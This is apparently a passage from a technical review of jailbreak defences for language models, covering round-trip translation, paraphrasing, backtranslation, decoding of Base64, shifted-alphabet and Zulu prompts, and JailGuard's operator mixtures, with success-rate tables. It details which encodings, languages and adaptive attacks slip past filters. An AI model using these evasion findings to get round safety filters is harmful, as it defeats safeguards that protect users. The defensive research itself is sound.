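Inserting characters leaves most of a prompt's words in place, even when the edits fall on the right sentences. Translating the prompt into another language and back changes much of its wording. The aim is to preserve the meaning of an ordinary request while removing the phrasing a jailbreak depends on.

### Versions of the operator

JailGuard's translation operator translates the prompt into a randomly chosen language for each variant, then translates it back. In *Round Trip Translation Defence against Large Language Model Jailbreaking Attacks*, Yung, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2024) used Google Translate to put each prompt through three languages in a row before returning it to English. They chose languages outside the Indo-European family, which includes English, French, Russian and Hindi. The model answers the translated prompt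 in place of the original, so this is substitution and takes one call to the model.

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, translate the prompt into French but not back into English. Their system, SemanticSmooth, has the protected model itself produce ten French translations, with some random variation, and answer each one in English. A majority vote decides the outcome, as in SmoothLLM, so each prompt requires ten translations and ten answers. French translation is one of seven rewritings that SemanticSmooth can apply, and the results below are for French alone.

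### What translation removes

One effect of translation on an attack is to change exact strings and fixed phrases, because translation is meant to preserve meaning, not characters. Ji and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is lower for text that a model predicts more easily. On Vicuna, prompts with a GCG suffix had a perplexity of 8.29, compared with 3.89 for their French versions and 2.95 for prompts without an attack.

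Some of the suffix may survive translation, though. In one printed example, the French version kept the suffix's programming terms unchanged. Ji and colleagues also had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts in English and sorted the results by hand. The gibberish vanished in 17 cases, and in the other 83 Vicuna turned it into a readable instruction, such as a request for a particular format, a cheerful tone or an answer written as code. Rewriting can therefore turn an attack that depends on exact characters into a weak attempt at persuasion.

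Second, round-trip translation replaces unusual wording with common wording. Many persuasive jailbreaks avoid the plain name of what they ask for, and a translator tends to choose the ordinary term. In an example from Yung and colleagues, "driving while under the influence" came back as "drunk driving", and the model then refused. They expected languages distant from English to work best because the translator has to use more general terms.

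To test this, the researchers took 50 PAIR prompts for each of four models and translated each set ten times. The prompts came back 6 to 7% shorter, with almost 20% fewer words outside the Oxford 3000, a list of common English words. A cut of 6 or 7% is too small to remove a fictional setting, so the simpler vocabulary would have to account for most of the effect. This explanation is plausible, but the data do not establish it, because the researchers did not check whether the prompts that lost the most uncommon words were also the ones that stopped working.

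### PAIR attacks after a round trip

Yung and colleagues tried several routes on PAIR prompts aimed at Vicuna, averaging over ten sets of translations:

| Route | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No translation | 98% |
| One random language and back | 52% |
| Three random languages and back | 31% |
| Three non-Indo-European languages and back | 26% |

The first language accounts for nearly two thirds of the improvement. Three distant languages did as well as five random ones, so choosing distant languages saves two translations. The three distant languages also gave steadier results than three random ones.

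The three-language route stopped about 70% of PAIR attacks on average across Vicuna, GPT-4, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. It did 10 to 30% better than asking GPT-4 to paraphrase the prompt, swap in synonyms, change the forms of words or use the passive voice. GPT-4 sometimes returned the text unaltered, so the researchers checked its paraphrases by hand.

Translation stopped just over 70% of GCG suffix attacks on Vicuna. SmoothLLM's character edits did much better in its developers' own tests, where under 1% of such attacks still worked. The gap could arise because some suffixes pass through the translator unchanged or with their meaning intact. MathAttack rewords mathematics problems so that a model gets them wrong, and translation stopped about 40% of 300 such prompts on GPT-4.

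Round-trip translation can make an attack fail by exposing its purpose, but also by garbling the request over three translations. GPT-4 solved noticeably fewer ordinary school mathematics problems after the same round trip, so some meaning does get lost.

### One way into French

Ji and colleagues ran two kinds of test on 50 harmful requests. In the first, they created attack prompts against the undefended model and then sent them to the defended one. In the second, they ran the attack program directly against the defended model. Besides PAIR, they used AutoDAN, a program that refines long handwritten templates by genetic search.

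| Target and attack | Fixed prompts: undefended | Fixed prompts: French | Adapted attack: undefended | Adapted attack: French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, PAIR | 100% | 46% | 76% | 72% |
| Vicuna, AutoDAN | 100% | 48% | 90% | 74% |
| Llama 2, PAIR | 86% | 60% | 16% | 8% |
| Llama 2, AutoDAN | 76% | 34% | 36% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5, PAIR | 92% | 48% | 52% | 42% |

The two kinds of test have different undefended rates, so each French figure should be compared with the undefended rate to its left. Translating through French roughly halved PAIR's success on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 when the prompts were fixed. When PAIR adapted to the defence, its success on Vicuna fell by four percentage points, or two requests out of 50, which is almost no protection.

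In one printed example, a persuasive prompt casts the model as a detective investigating a suspicious death. Vicuna's faulty French turned "a seemingly natural cause" into "an apparent cause", but the translation kept the detective and the story, and Vicuna answered in character. Summarising the prompt worked better than translating it, reducing PAIR's success rate on Vicuna to 28% for fixed prompts and 38% for adapted ones. Ji and colleagues suggest that a summary can drop the fictional setting, whereas a translation normally keeps every sentence.

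### Why the results differ

The two studies got similar results against PAIR on Vicuna when each used a single language. Translating prompts into a random language and back left 52% of attacks working in Yung and colleagues' study, and translating them into French without translating them back left 46% working in SemanticSmooth's. Yung and colleagues reduced their figure to 31% with three random languages and to 26% with three distant ones. They also used a dedicated translation service, whereas SemanticSmooth has a chatbot do the translation, and neither study tested how much that difference matters.

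The 26% and the 72% are not comparable, because Yung and colleagues tested only prompts written without the defence in mind. Their result shows how well translation handles attacks already in circulation. Ji and colleagues give the only figures here for an attacker who adapts to translation, and those figures are much worse. A three-language chain might resist such an attacker better than French did, but the fixed-prompt results don't establish that.

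JailGuard's figures look better still. With GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 as the target, its translation operator flagged 90.31% of templates collected from the web and 88.84% of attacks on known gaps in safety training. Random deletion, the best character operator on the templates, flagged 73.2% of them. On the attacks that exploit gaps in training, translation led random replacement by only about three percentage points. Translation flagged about 79% of the remaining 2,389 attacks, most of them prompt injections, which is within the range that character edits achieved on injections.

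Much of JailGuard's high recall comes from its decision rule. It can flag a prompt when the attack fails on just one of eight variants, while a vote needs the attack to fail on at least half of the copies. Translation can therefore be a good operator for a detector even if it is a weak one for a vote.

The random choice of language also makes JailGuard's variants differ more than ten variants translated through French would. Some of the divergence JailGuard measures probably comes from mistranslation rather than from a broken attack. Translation errors also affect harmless prompts, and the translation operator raised false alarms on about a fifth of them.

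### A name that becomes a word

Zhang and colleagues print a long role-play jailbreak before and after translation. It tells the model to play a character whose name is an acronym that spells "aim". The whole role depends on this name, which the prompt repeats constantly. The translator put everything in lower case and treated the name as an ordinary word, rendering it as "end" in one sentence, "intend" in two others and "aim" elsewhere. As a result, the prompt more or less stopped describing a single character.

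The translator also damaged the character's rules. The original says the character will never tell its creator that it "can't" do something. After the round trip, the character would never say that "you can do something", which is nearly the opposite. "Amoral" became "pool". But the statement that the character has no ethical guidelines came back almost word for word, so a model might still have complied.

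For a defender this looks like a success, since random character edits would have left the name and nearly all the rules readable. But the translator's mistakes did not depend on the text being an attack. It could make the same mistakes when a patient asks which medicines she can't take together, or when an office worker wants an email to a colleague called Will or Rose. Later steps would not detect the error, because the translated sentence can be fluent.

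The example also suggests that the defence may weaken as translation improves, because a poor translator breaks jailbreaks partly by making mistakes. A better translator would help ordinary users, but it would also translate persuasive jailbreaks more faithfully, leaving only the shift towards common wording as protection.

### When rewording makes a request look safer

Common wording does not always make a model refuse. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested a defence in which the model rewords the prompt in the same language before answering. They used plain unsafe questions with no jailbreak around them, and counted how often each model failed to refuse:

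| Model | No defence | Rewording first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5% | 31.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.1% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 15.0% | 19.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.0% | 31.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 31.5% | 30.2% |

Rewording let through more unsafe questions on five of the six models, and about four times as many on Llama. The benchmark's explanation is that paraphrasing often keeps the harmful intent. That explains why rewording didn't help, but not why it let more questions through. The model doing the rewording probably sometimes chose milder words, which made the question easier to answer.

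These tests involved no second language, and rewording is more likely to disrupt an attacker's roundabout prompt than a blunt question. They are still evidence against the idea that rewriting reliably makes clear what a prompt is asking for. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of safety across languages, includes repeated round-trip translation among its attacks because the process makes the meaning drift and might affect whether a model refuses. A defender who translates every prompt should therefore also test the defense on plain harmful requests, which most models already refuse without it.

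### Earlier evidence from text classifiers

Researchers tried round-trip translation against a different kind of attack before they applied it to jailbreaks. Bhandari and Chen (2023), in *Lost In Translation*, studied programs that change a few words or letters in a film review so that a classifier misjudges whether it is favourable, while a person still reads it correctly. They ran six such programs on 1,000 random reviews from a standard collection to attack a classifier built on BERT. They then translated the altered reviews into Spanish, German and French and back with open translation models, and ran the classifier on the results.

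On average, over 66% of the altered reviews stopped fooling the classifier after a round trip through at least one of the three languages. This share was lowest for BAE, which uses a language model to suggest replacement words, and highest for TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms. Fewer reviews stopped fooling the classifier for two of the languages, and fewer still for all three.

The 66% figure overstates the defence's effectiveness, because a defender does not know in advance which language will break a given attack. With any single language, about half of TextFooler's altered reviews still worked. Bhandari and Chen also found that an attacker who accounts for round-trip translation can overcome it.

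The classifier tests support the first effect of translation, the loss of exact wording, because these attacks depend on particular words. They provide little evidence about persuasive jailbreaks, which work through their meaning. Translation can also change how the classifier labels a borderline review that nobody has attacked, so some of the 66% may not reflect broken attacks.

### The "backtranslation" defence

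"Backtranslation" has two meanings in this field. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for a round trip from English to Chinese and back. This is meant to remove hidden triggers, which are patterns that an attacker has trained a model to react to by tampering with its training data. The review reports that nearly all the attacks tested against this defence remained effective, though it helped with some triggers that vary between inputs.

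Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, use the same word for a defence that involves no second language. It works backwards from the model's answer to the request that probably produced it:

1. The model answers the original prompt. If it refuses, the user gets a standard refusal.
2. A second model reads the answer and guesses the request behind it, choosing the most harmful guess if several fit.
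3. The system checks that the guess fits the answer. If it doesn't, the user gets the original answer.
4. The model answers the guessed request. If it refuses, the system refuses the original prompt too. Otherwise the user gets the original answer.

The check in the third step uses the average log-probability of the answer's first N tokens, given the guessed request S′:

l = (1/N) · Σ log P(Oᵢ | S′, O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁), summed from i = 1 to N,

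where Oᵢ is the answer's i-th token. If l falls below −2, the system discards the guess.

In one example, a PAIR prompt asks for an elaborate heist plan in the voice of a criminal mastermind. GPT-3.5 complied with a paraphrase that kept the mastermind and the plan. The defence then guessed the request from GPT-3.5's answer, producing "Steal from a high-value target", which GPT-3.5 refused. Both this defence and round-trip translation try to recover a plain request that the model already refuses. Round-trip translation works from the prompt, which an attacker writes directly, while this defence works from the answer, which an attacker can influence only through the model.

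The table gives attack success rates, converted from the published defence success rates. An attack counted as successful only if a GPT-4 judge gave the answer the top harmfulness score of 10. In the rows marked "adapted", PAIR attacked the defended system directly.

| Target and attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | Paraphrase | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, GCG | 92% | 8% | 16% | 2% |
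| Vicuna, AutoDAN | 96% | 76% | 70% | 4% |
| Vicuna, PAIR | 92% | 24% | 20% | 6% |
| Vicuna, PAIR adapted | 92% | 98% | 96% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5, PAIR | 64% | 30% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5, PAIR adapted | 64% | 72% | 36% | 24% |

On Vicuna, paraphrasing, like French translation, worked well against fixed prompts but barely worked once the attack adapted. Backtranslation also became less effective but still stopped more than half of the adapted attacks. Wang, Bai and colleagues did not test adapted versions of GCG or AutoDAN, which need output probabilities that a multi-stage defence does not readily provide.

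Ordinary users get the model's answer to their original prompt, so the defence cannot introduce a mistranslated name or drop a "not". The only error it can add is refusing a prompt the model should have answered. The defence lowered the average quality score of Vicuna's answers from 6.80 to 6.34 on a scale of 1 to 10, or to 6.11 without the check in the third step. Vicuna took 42 seconds to answer an ordinary prompt without a defence, 87 with backtranslation and 128 with SmoothLLM. Stopping the second answer after 20 tokens, enough to recognise most refusals, cut the time with backtranslation to 50 seconds.

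Researchers still compare newer detectors against this method. *Prefix Probing* (2025), for example, includes a version that checks whether the guessed prompt is harmful. The method depends on the defended model refusing plain harmful requests, and its developers warn that it may not handle answers in cipher. It would also do little against most prompt injections. If the answer is "Not spam", a second model could guess only that someone had asked whether a message was spam, and the defended model has no reason to refuse that question.

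## Translation and decoding against encoded prompts

Rewording a prompt helps only if the rewording program can read it. Some attackers encode a forbidden request in Base64 (a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and two symbols), shift every letter along the alphabet, or translate the request into a language that is rare online. The text that reaches a filter in front of the model then looks nothing like a harmful request, but the model may still understand and answer it.

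### Why encoded requests get past a filter

A large model incidentally learns Base64, simple ciphers and dozens of languages from its original training text. Developers then use a much smaller set of examples, mostly in plain English and a few other major languages, to train it to refuse harmful requests. The model can therefore read many kinds of text in which it was never trained to refuse. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) calls this "mismatched generalization", a term Wei and colleagues coined in 2023.

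Filters can have the same gap. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard 3 on 1,879 harmful prompts. The filter caught 81.64% of them in plain form, 32.73% in Zulu, 4.84% after an alphabet shift and 2.55% in Base64.

The models behind the filters have improved, at least for rare languages. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025 with single harmful requests in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. The paper compares this with a 2023 result of 83% for Swahili on GPT-3.5. The real drop is probably smaller, because the 2023 rates of around 80% appear to come from requests that also carried a jailbreak instruction, and because the newer test used only the 47 best-translated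 prompts. Conversations of several turns worked far more often, at 41.8% to 70.9% in Swahili depending on the model, but the rates in English were higher still, at 52.7% to 83.6%.

### Disrupting and revealing

A defence can disrupt encoded text, damaging it until the model can no longer read it, or reveal it by restoring plain English so that a filter or the model's own safety training can recognise the request. Disrupting the text requires no knowledge of the code, but it also ruins harmless encoded text. A revealing defence can leave the user's text unchanged and send the decoded copy only to the filter. However, it must first identify the encoding, and it fails if the filter then misses the plain request.

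Character edits disrupt some encodings far more than others. In a shifted alphabet or a Zulu sentence, an edit amounts to a typo. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, so deleting one character shifts the grouping and scrambles everything after it. A 60-character request becomes 80 characters in Base64. JailGuard's random deletion, at 0.5% per character, would alter such a string in about a third of variants, and would alter at least one of eight variants 96% of the time. If the model can read the intact string, the variants' answers should then usually diverge.

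These are estimates, not test results. Zhang and colleagues' attack list for JailGuard has no separate category for Base64, ciphers or rare languages. Their attacks on known gaps in safety training may include some encoded prompts, since they draw on 2023 work by Wei and colleagues that used encodings, but the published results do not report those prompts separately.

### A round trip through another language

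Translating a prompt into another language and back has a different effect on each of these encodings.

A translator will probably treat a Base64 string as one long unknown word and copy it unchanged, in which case the defence does nothing. Some translators, however, put text in lower case, as happened in the role-play prompt that Zhang and colleagues printed, and Base64 treats capital and small letters as different characters. The word "museum" is bXVzZXVt in Base64, but bxvzzxvt decodes to the letter "o" and five bytes that are not readable text. Whether translation breaks a Base64 prompt could therefore depend on how the translator handles capitals.

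Shifting the alphabet keeps spaces and word lengths, so with a shift of three, "the museum" becomes "wkh pxvhxp". A translator may copy such words, treat them as names, or mistake a few of them for real words in some language. Translation might therefore damage parts of the message, but it would not decode the rest.

Whether translation helps an English-only filter detect a request written in Zulu depends on the final language. JailGuard translates each variant back into its original language, so a Zulu prompt comes back in Zulu, which doesn't help the filter. The three-language defence by Yung and colleagues ends in English, so it would reveal the request, but they tested it only on English prompts.

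The closest available test of translation against Base64 prompts used summarising instead. In *Blind, Not Weak*, a Base64 attack on the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B succeeded more often when SemanticSmooth summarised the prompts. This may be because the defence makes five attempts and returns one of the answers, which gives the model more chances to comply. Summarising had little chance of recovering the requests, since the same model never restated a Base64 request correctly.

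### How DecipherGuard decodes a prompt

Yang and colleagues built DecipherGuard while working with Transurban, a toll-road operator that runs a customer chatbot. It puts a set of decoders in front of Llama Guard 3:

1. A program tries to decode the prompt as Base64. If the result is readable text, that text goes to the filter.
2. Otherwise, a language detector examines the prompt. If the language is Zulu, Google's translation service turns it into English.
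3. Otherwise, the program tries every shift of the alphabet, including no shift at all, and runs the language detector on each result. It passes on the version that looks like English.
4. Llama Guard 3 classifies the text as safe or unsafe.

An ordinary English prompt passes through unchanged because the detector recognises it as English before the program shifts any letters. In the paper's written description, the program chooses the most English-like of the 26 versions, but in the printed algorithm it stops at the first version the detector labels English. The difference could matter for very short prompts, which give the detector little text to work with.

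The researchers also fine-tuned the filter. They froze its 8 billion parameters and added about 4 million new ones, replacing each weight matrix W with W + AB, where A and B are narrow matrices of rank 8. Training on 940 jailbreak prompts took 58 minutes on two graphics cards. The table shows the share of prompts caught for each encoding, with the decoders and the fine-tuning both in place:

| Encoding | Llama Guard 3 alone | DecipherGuard |
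|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.55% | 98.74% |
| Shifted alphabet | 4.84% | 84.91% |
| Zulu | 32.73% | 76.33% |

Decoding adds about 38 milliseconds to the filter's 333. Nearly all of that time goes to the alphabet shifts, each of which needs its own call to the language detector. The Zulu step takes a median of only half a millisecond, presumably because most prompts are not in Zulu and never reach the translation service, so Zulu speakers would wait longer.

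### What the decoders add

Yang and colleagues removed each component in turn and measured recall over ten kinds of jailbreak, including the three encodings above. The false alarm rates below are calculated from their published combined score, √(recall × (1 − false alarm rate)).

| Version | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.65% | 0.1% |
| With decoding | 76.23% | 0.1% |
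| With fine-tuning | 92.31% | 0.9% |
| With both | 94.05% | 1.1% |

Decoding adds 18.58 points on the unmodified filter. If the whole gain came from the three encodings, average recall on them rose from 13% to about 75%, close to the filter's 82% on plain harmful prompts. The decoders therefore seem to work, and the filter itself probably causes most of the remaining misses.

Decoding adds very little recall once the filter has been fine-tuned. The paper's introduction gives the gain as 0.42 points (91.67% to 92.09%), but its results section gives it as 1.74. The larger number is more likely to be right, because the full system has a combined score of 96.44%, and with a recall of 92.09% that score could be at most 95.96%, even with no false alarms.

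This does not show that fine-tuning makes decoding unnecessary. Every example in the fine-tuning set was an attack labeled "unsafe", and the test attacks came from the same ten methods. A filter could score well by learning to treat Base64 itself as a bad sign, whatever the string contains. The 2,000 harmless test prompts were ordinary, unencoded instructions, so they could not reveal this shortcut. Decoding should help most in telling harmful encoded messages from harmless ones, which the experiment did not measure.

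### Letting the model do the decoding

A fixed list of decoders handles only the encodings on the list. *Blind, Not Weak*, from July 2026, tested a more general method on two open vision-language models. The protected model first transcribes any text in an image, then restates the request in one or two plain English sentences without answering it. If the restatement passes a filter, the model answers the original input. An optional re-check also screens the undecoded text.

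Four of the five filters could read only text, and they blocked 0% of attacks when the request arrived inside an image. With the transcript from the first step, they blocked 67% to 90%.

Decoding was less reliable and sometimes removed the cue that the filter needed. One attack scatters a request across a picture grid among unrelated items. With the filter WildGuard in front of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this attack succeeded 5% of the time when the filter screened the raw transcript and 26% when it screened the decoded version. The transcript contained most of the telling words, whereas the decoded version reduced them to a vague summary. Averaged over five kinds of image attack, the success rate was 2.4% without decoding and 12.0% with it. Decoding did help ordinary users, because the system refused 57% of a set of harmless but alarming-sounding questions with decoding and 76% without it.

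The same thing happened with requests placed inside a program-code template. Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of them in raw form but only 21% after decoding, because the restatement described a programming task and left out the harmful sentence hidden in the code's data. Attack success rose from 2% to 49%.

The re-check was meant to repair such losses. To measure it, the study counted a request as broken if any one of eleven encodings worked. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two of the filters were:

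| Setup | WildGuard: requests broken | WildGuard: harmless questions refused | Llama Guard 3: requests broken | Llama Guard 3: harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 77% | 48.2% | 66% | 29.0% |
| With decoding | 68% | 62.3% | 78% | 33.2% |
| With decoding and re-check | 43% | 83.3% | 49% | 35.5% |

With no filter, attacks succeeded on 89% of the requests and the model refused 25.8% of the harmless questions. None of the 30 setups kept attack success to 40% or less while refusing fewer than 70% of the harmless questions. The harmless questions were chosen to sound suspicious, so ordinary questions would be refused much less often, but there is clearly a trade-off between blocking attacks and answering harmless questions.

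A model that fails to decode a prompt may still act on it, so the model is not necessarily the best decoder for itself. Qwen restated the request hidden in the code template correctly in only 4% of cases, yet it complied in 59% when no defence was used, because it reassembled the sentence while completing the program. Qwen also recovered none of the Base64 requests, which an ordinary program decoded perfectly, but that attack succeeded only 1% of the time.

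### Asking what a prompt is trying to do

A defence can also ask a model to infer the purpose behind a prompt. Intention Analysis, a method from 2024, has the model state the user's main intention before it answers. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns*, tested it against their own system, EDDF, which looks for the strategy of an attack and does not try to restore the request. A model describes the strategies in a collection of known jailbreaks, such as assigning a persona or dismissing ethical rules, and the system stores each description as a vector. For a new prompt, it does the following:

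1. The model describes the prompt's strategy. For "How can I kill a Python process?" the description is a neutral technical question about ending a process.
2. The system compares this description with the stored ones and retrieves the five closest, if any has a cosine similarity above 0.5.
3. The model receives the prompt, its description and the retrieved examples, and decides whether the prompt is harmful.

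The test is unusually relevant to encoded text. Its attacks included Morse code, shifted alphabets, rearranged letters and translations into eight languages, alongside role-play and stories. Its harmless prompts included ordinary instructions in the same kinds of disguise. With the model Qwen-Plus, the results over all the attack methods together were:

| Defence | Attack success rate | False alarm rate |
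|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 42.40% | 8.30% |
| Intention Analysis | 25.41% | 34.89% |
| EDDF | 5.71% | 2.18% |

Intention Analysis flagged more than a third of the harmless prompts. Xiang and colleagues think the disguise misled the model into inferring bad intentions where there were none. EDDF's false alarms similarly rose to 36.29% when they removed its last step and flagged any prompt whose strategy resembled a known attack. A disguise is weak evidence of harm, so some later step has to check the content.

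The 2.18% is probably optimistic. Retrieving three examples instead of five raised it to 7.55%, and retrieving seven raised it to 10.21%, so the result is sensitive to a setting that the researchers seem to have chosen using the test data. EDDF also depends on a capable model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate was 25.93% and the false alarm rate was 17.17%.

### Unknown and nested encodings

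A cipher that shifts the alphabet has 25 possible keys, and a program can try them all in milliseconds. One that scrambles the alphabet has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, and invented codes can also replace units longer than single letters. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) cites work on such invented mappings and concludes that filtering them all is impractical. EDDF might match an invented code to a type of disguise already in its database, but Xiang and colleagues concede that it cannot stop strategies missing from that database.

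A language model has an advantage in decoding invented codes because the prompt must explain the code to the target model, and the decoder receives the same explanation. To use it, the decoder must be about as capable as the target, but filters are usually much smaller to keep them fast. A more capable decoder does not always help, either. When *Blind, Not Weak* replaced its 7-billion-parameter decoder with one ten times larger, the defence improved on images but got worse on text, and neither filter in the test showed a significant change overall.

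Nested encodings, in which one code wraps another, are more an engineering problem than a fundamental one. DecipherGuard's printed algorithm decodes only one layer. A developer could repeat the decoding until the text stops changing and limit the number of rounds, since each one takes time. Yang and colleagues did not test this.

### Ordinary users of codes and rare languages

Many people send chatbots encoded text for good reasons. Programmers paste in configuration files and emails that contain Base64, and students ask about cipher exercises. Defences that disrupt the prompt work badly for these users. JailGuard's random deletion would damage a 200-character string in about 63% of variants, so a request to decode it could easily produce eight different answers and a false alarm.

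Defences that decode the encoded text do better, provided that the decoder checks that its output is text. For example, the word "time" is valid Base64 but decodes to three bytes that are not text, and without this check the filter would receive those bytes instead of the word. A useful decoder must also find encoded passages inside longer documents, such as an attachment in the middle of an email.

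People who write in rare languages have more to lose from false alarms, because they cannot simply switch to another language. The Zulu prompts in DecipherGuard's fine-tuning set were all harmful, and the harmless test prompts were in English, so its false alarm rate on harmless Zulu prompts is unknown and could be high. The system translates no language other than Zulu. It tries alphabet shifts on messages in languages such as Swahili or Spanish. These messages should come through unchanged unless the detector mistakes a shifted version for English.

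Adding more languages would bring more translation errors. Marx and Dunaiski ran English prompts through Google Translate into each of four African languages and back, then compared the results with the originals using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for overlapping word sequences. Afrikaans scored 0.67, Swahili 0.52, Zulu 0.50 and Xhosa 0.48. Rewording explains some of the mismatch, but in the languages with lower scores attacks succeeded less often and models gave more irrelevant answers, which suggests that the translations also lost meaning. A filter that relies on such translations will sometimes judge a request that differs in meaning from the user's. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) notes that most earlier work was done on English and did not test attacks against defences, so there is little evidence on how often this happens.

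The newest evidence comes from *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026), which tested 19 filters that supervise agents. The filters judged whether 1,220 recorded steps, in each of which an agent was about to use a tool, were safe. The researchers then translated only the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili or Amharic. Among the nine filters with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the share of verdicts that changed exceeded each filter's normal variation by 1.5 percentage points for French, rising to 4.4 for Amharic.

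With requests in Amharic rather than English, the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 blocked 5.0 percentage points more of the harmless steps, while the smaller Nemotron Nano 9B missed 7.4 points more of the attacks. A single Turkish request raised the share of steps that one specialised filter blocked from 12% to 92%. Rewording the requests in English had much less effect, so the language was the main cause. Many of the extra changes occurred on steps where the agent's notes repeated the request in English, which suggests that some filters treated the language mismatch as suspicious.

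Translating the request into English before the filter sees it might remove that mismatch, though Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not test this as a defence. The strongest filters would gain little. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no significant change in the three languages they tested it on, which did not include Swahili or Amharic. Gemini 3.8 Flash showed no change in any of the five languages, and its verdicts stayed the same in all 3,660 comparisons when the researchers withheld the user's request. It was judging the steps without using the request, so the request's language could not affect it.

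## Combining operators

Every operator works poorly against some kinds of attack. Scattered punctuation leaves a long role-play readable, a translator may copy a Base64 string unchanged, and random typing errors hardly affect a persuasive story. A defender doesn't know which kind of attack will come, so it makes sense to use several operators. JailGuard edits different copies of a prompt with different operators, picked at random. SemanticSmooth can pick operators to suit the prompt, and a 2026 defence applies one operator on top of another.

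### JailGuard's mixture

JailGuard draws one operator for each variant from a pool of three and applies it to the original prompt. It makes each draw independently, and the probabilities are the same for every prompt. It never stacks operators, so no variant is both punctuated and translated. With the default of eight variants, the draws work out as follows:

| Operator | Probability | Average number of variants | Chance of no such variant |
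|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation insertion | 0.24 | 1.9 | 11% |
| Targeted insertion | 0.52 | 4.2 | 0.3% |
| Translation | 0.24 | 1.9 | 11% |

The last column is (1 − p)⁸, the chance that none of the eight variants uses an operator with probability p. All three operators appear in about 78% of sets. If only translation can break an attack, JailGuard will miss it at least 11% of the time, because that share of sets contains no translated variant. With four variants, the smallest number that Zhang and colleagues recommend, the figure rises to 33%.

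Each operator in the pool does well on a different measure. Targeted insertion has the highest accuracy of the eight text operators, punctuation insertion the highest precision, and translation the second-highest recall.

### Why a mixture can catch more than its parts

Character edits and translation fail on different attacks. Translation does well on long templates, but a short injected instruction in plain words may still work after translation, while a few inserted characters can disrupt the instruction. Synonym replacement was the best operator at detecting injections that simply append an instruction to the text, but it did worse than most on templates collected from the web.

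Variety also suits JailGuard's verdict rule, which works best when an attack fails on some copies and succeeds on others. Suppose two attacks have these invented chances of failing after a single edit:

| | Role-play template | Short injected instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Broken by punctuation insertion | 5% | 20% |
| Broken by targeted insertion | 10% | 30% |
| Broken by translation | 60% | 5% |
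| **Chance that eight copies disagree** | | |
| All targeted insertion | 57% | 94% |
| All translation | 98% | 34% |
| JailGuard's mixture | 85% | 86% |

Each operator used alone is excellent against one attack and poor against the other, while the mixture detects both about 85% of the time.

A majority vote would gain nothing like this. If operator j makes a copy with probability pⱼ and breaks the attack with probability αⱼ, then a copy from the mixture breaks it with probability

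α = Σ pⱼ · αⱼ,

which is only the weighted average. For the role-play template, α is 21%, and a vote over eight copies would stop the attack about 6% of the time.

The published results fit this account. Used alone, the three operators in the pool had recall of 65.70%, 79.15% and 83.43%, while the mixture reached 86.10%. For images, JailGuard mixes rotation, blurring and a reduction in the number of colours. Each caught between 75% and 78% of the attacks alone, and the mixture caught 88.25%. However, the text mixture raises more false alarms than either kind of insertion does alone.

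### How the search chose the mixture

Zhang and colleagues tested each operator separately and stored all the variants and the model's answers. They then gave an optimisation program the stored answers for a random 70% of the prompts. The program chose a pool of operators and their probabilities, drew stored answers in those proportions, calculated their divergence, and adjusted the pool and probabilities.

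Reusing the answers made the search affordable. Checking one prompt costs about a cent, so generating new answers to 7,000 prompts for a single mixture would have cost about $70. There are 56 ways to choose three operators out of eight, and each combination can have any number of probability settings.

The mixture's accuracy of 86.14% includes the 7,000 prompts used in the search, which matters because the mixture leads targeted insertion alone by only 1.41 percentage points. If its accuracy were two points lower on the 3,000 unseen prompts than on the others, it would score 84.74% on them, almost exactly what targeted insertion scores on the whole set. A gap that large seems unlikely, because the search adjusted only a pool and two free probabilities (the third follows from them) on thousands of examples. A separate score for the unseen prompts would have shown whether the lead holds there.

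Such a score would still not have shown how well JailGuard detects new kinds of attack, because a random split puts the same attack methods on both sides. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that performance may not hold for attacks outside their collection. A fairer test would tune the mixture on all but one attack method, then measure recall on the one left out.

The best mixture also depends on how common attacks are. Compared with targeted insertion, the mixture caught 278 more attacks and raised about 137 more false alarms. This improves accuracy on the test set, where 40% of prompts are attacks, but targeted insertion alone would be more accurate if attacks made up less than about a quarter of prompts. A search on realistic traffic, where attacks are rarer, would probably have given more weight to the gentler operators.

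### Other mixtures

To find out how much the tuning contributed, Zhang and colleagues replaced parts of the mixture with random choices:

| Operators | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned mixture | 86.14% | 80.58% | 86.10% |
| Same pool, random probabilities | 82.97% | 75.53% | 84.95% |
| Same probabilities, different pool | 79.18% | 70.01% | 83.88% |
| Random choice among all eight operators | 82.31% | 75.07% | 83.50% |
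| Targeted insertion alone | 84.73% | 82.04% | 79.15% |

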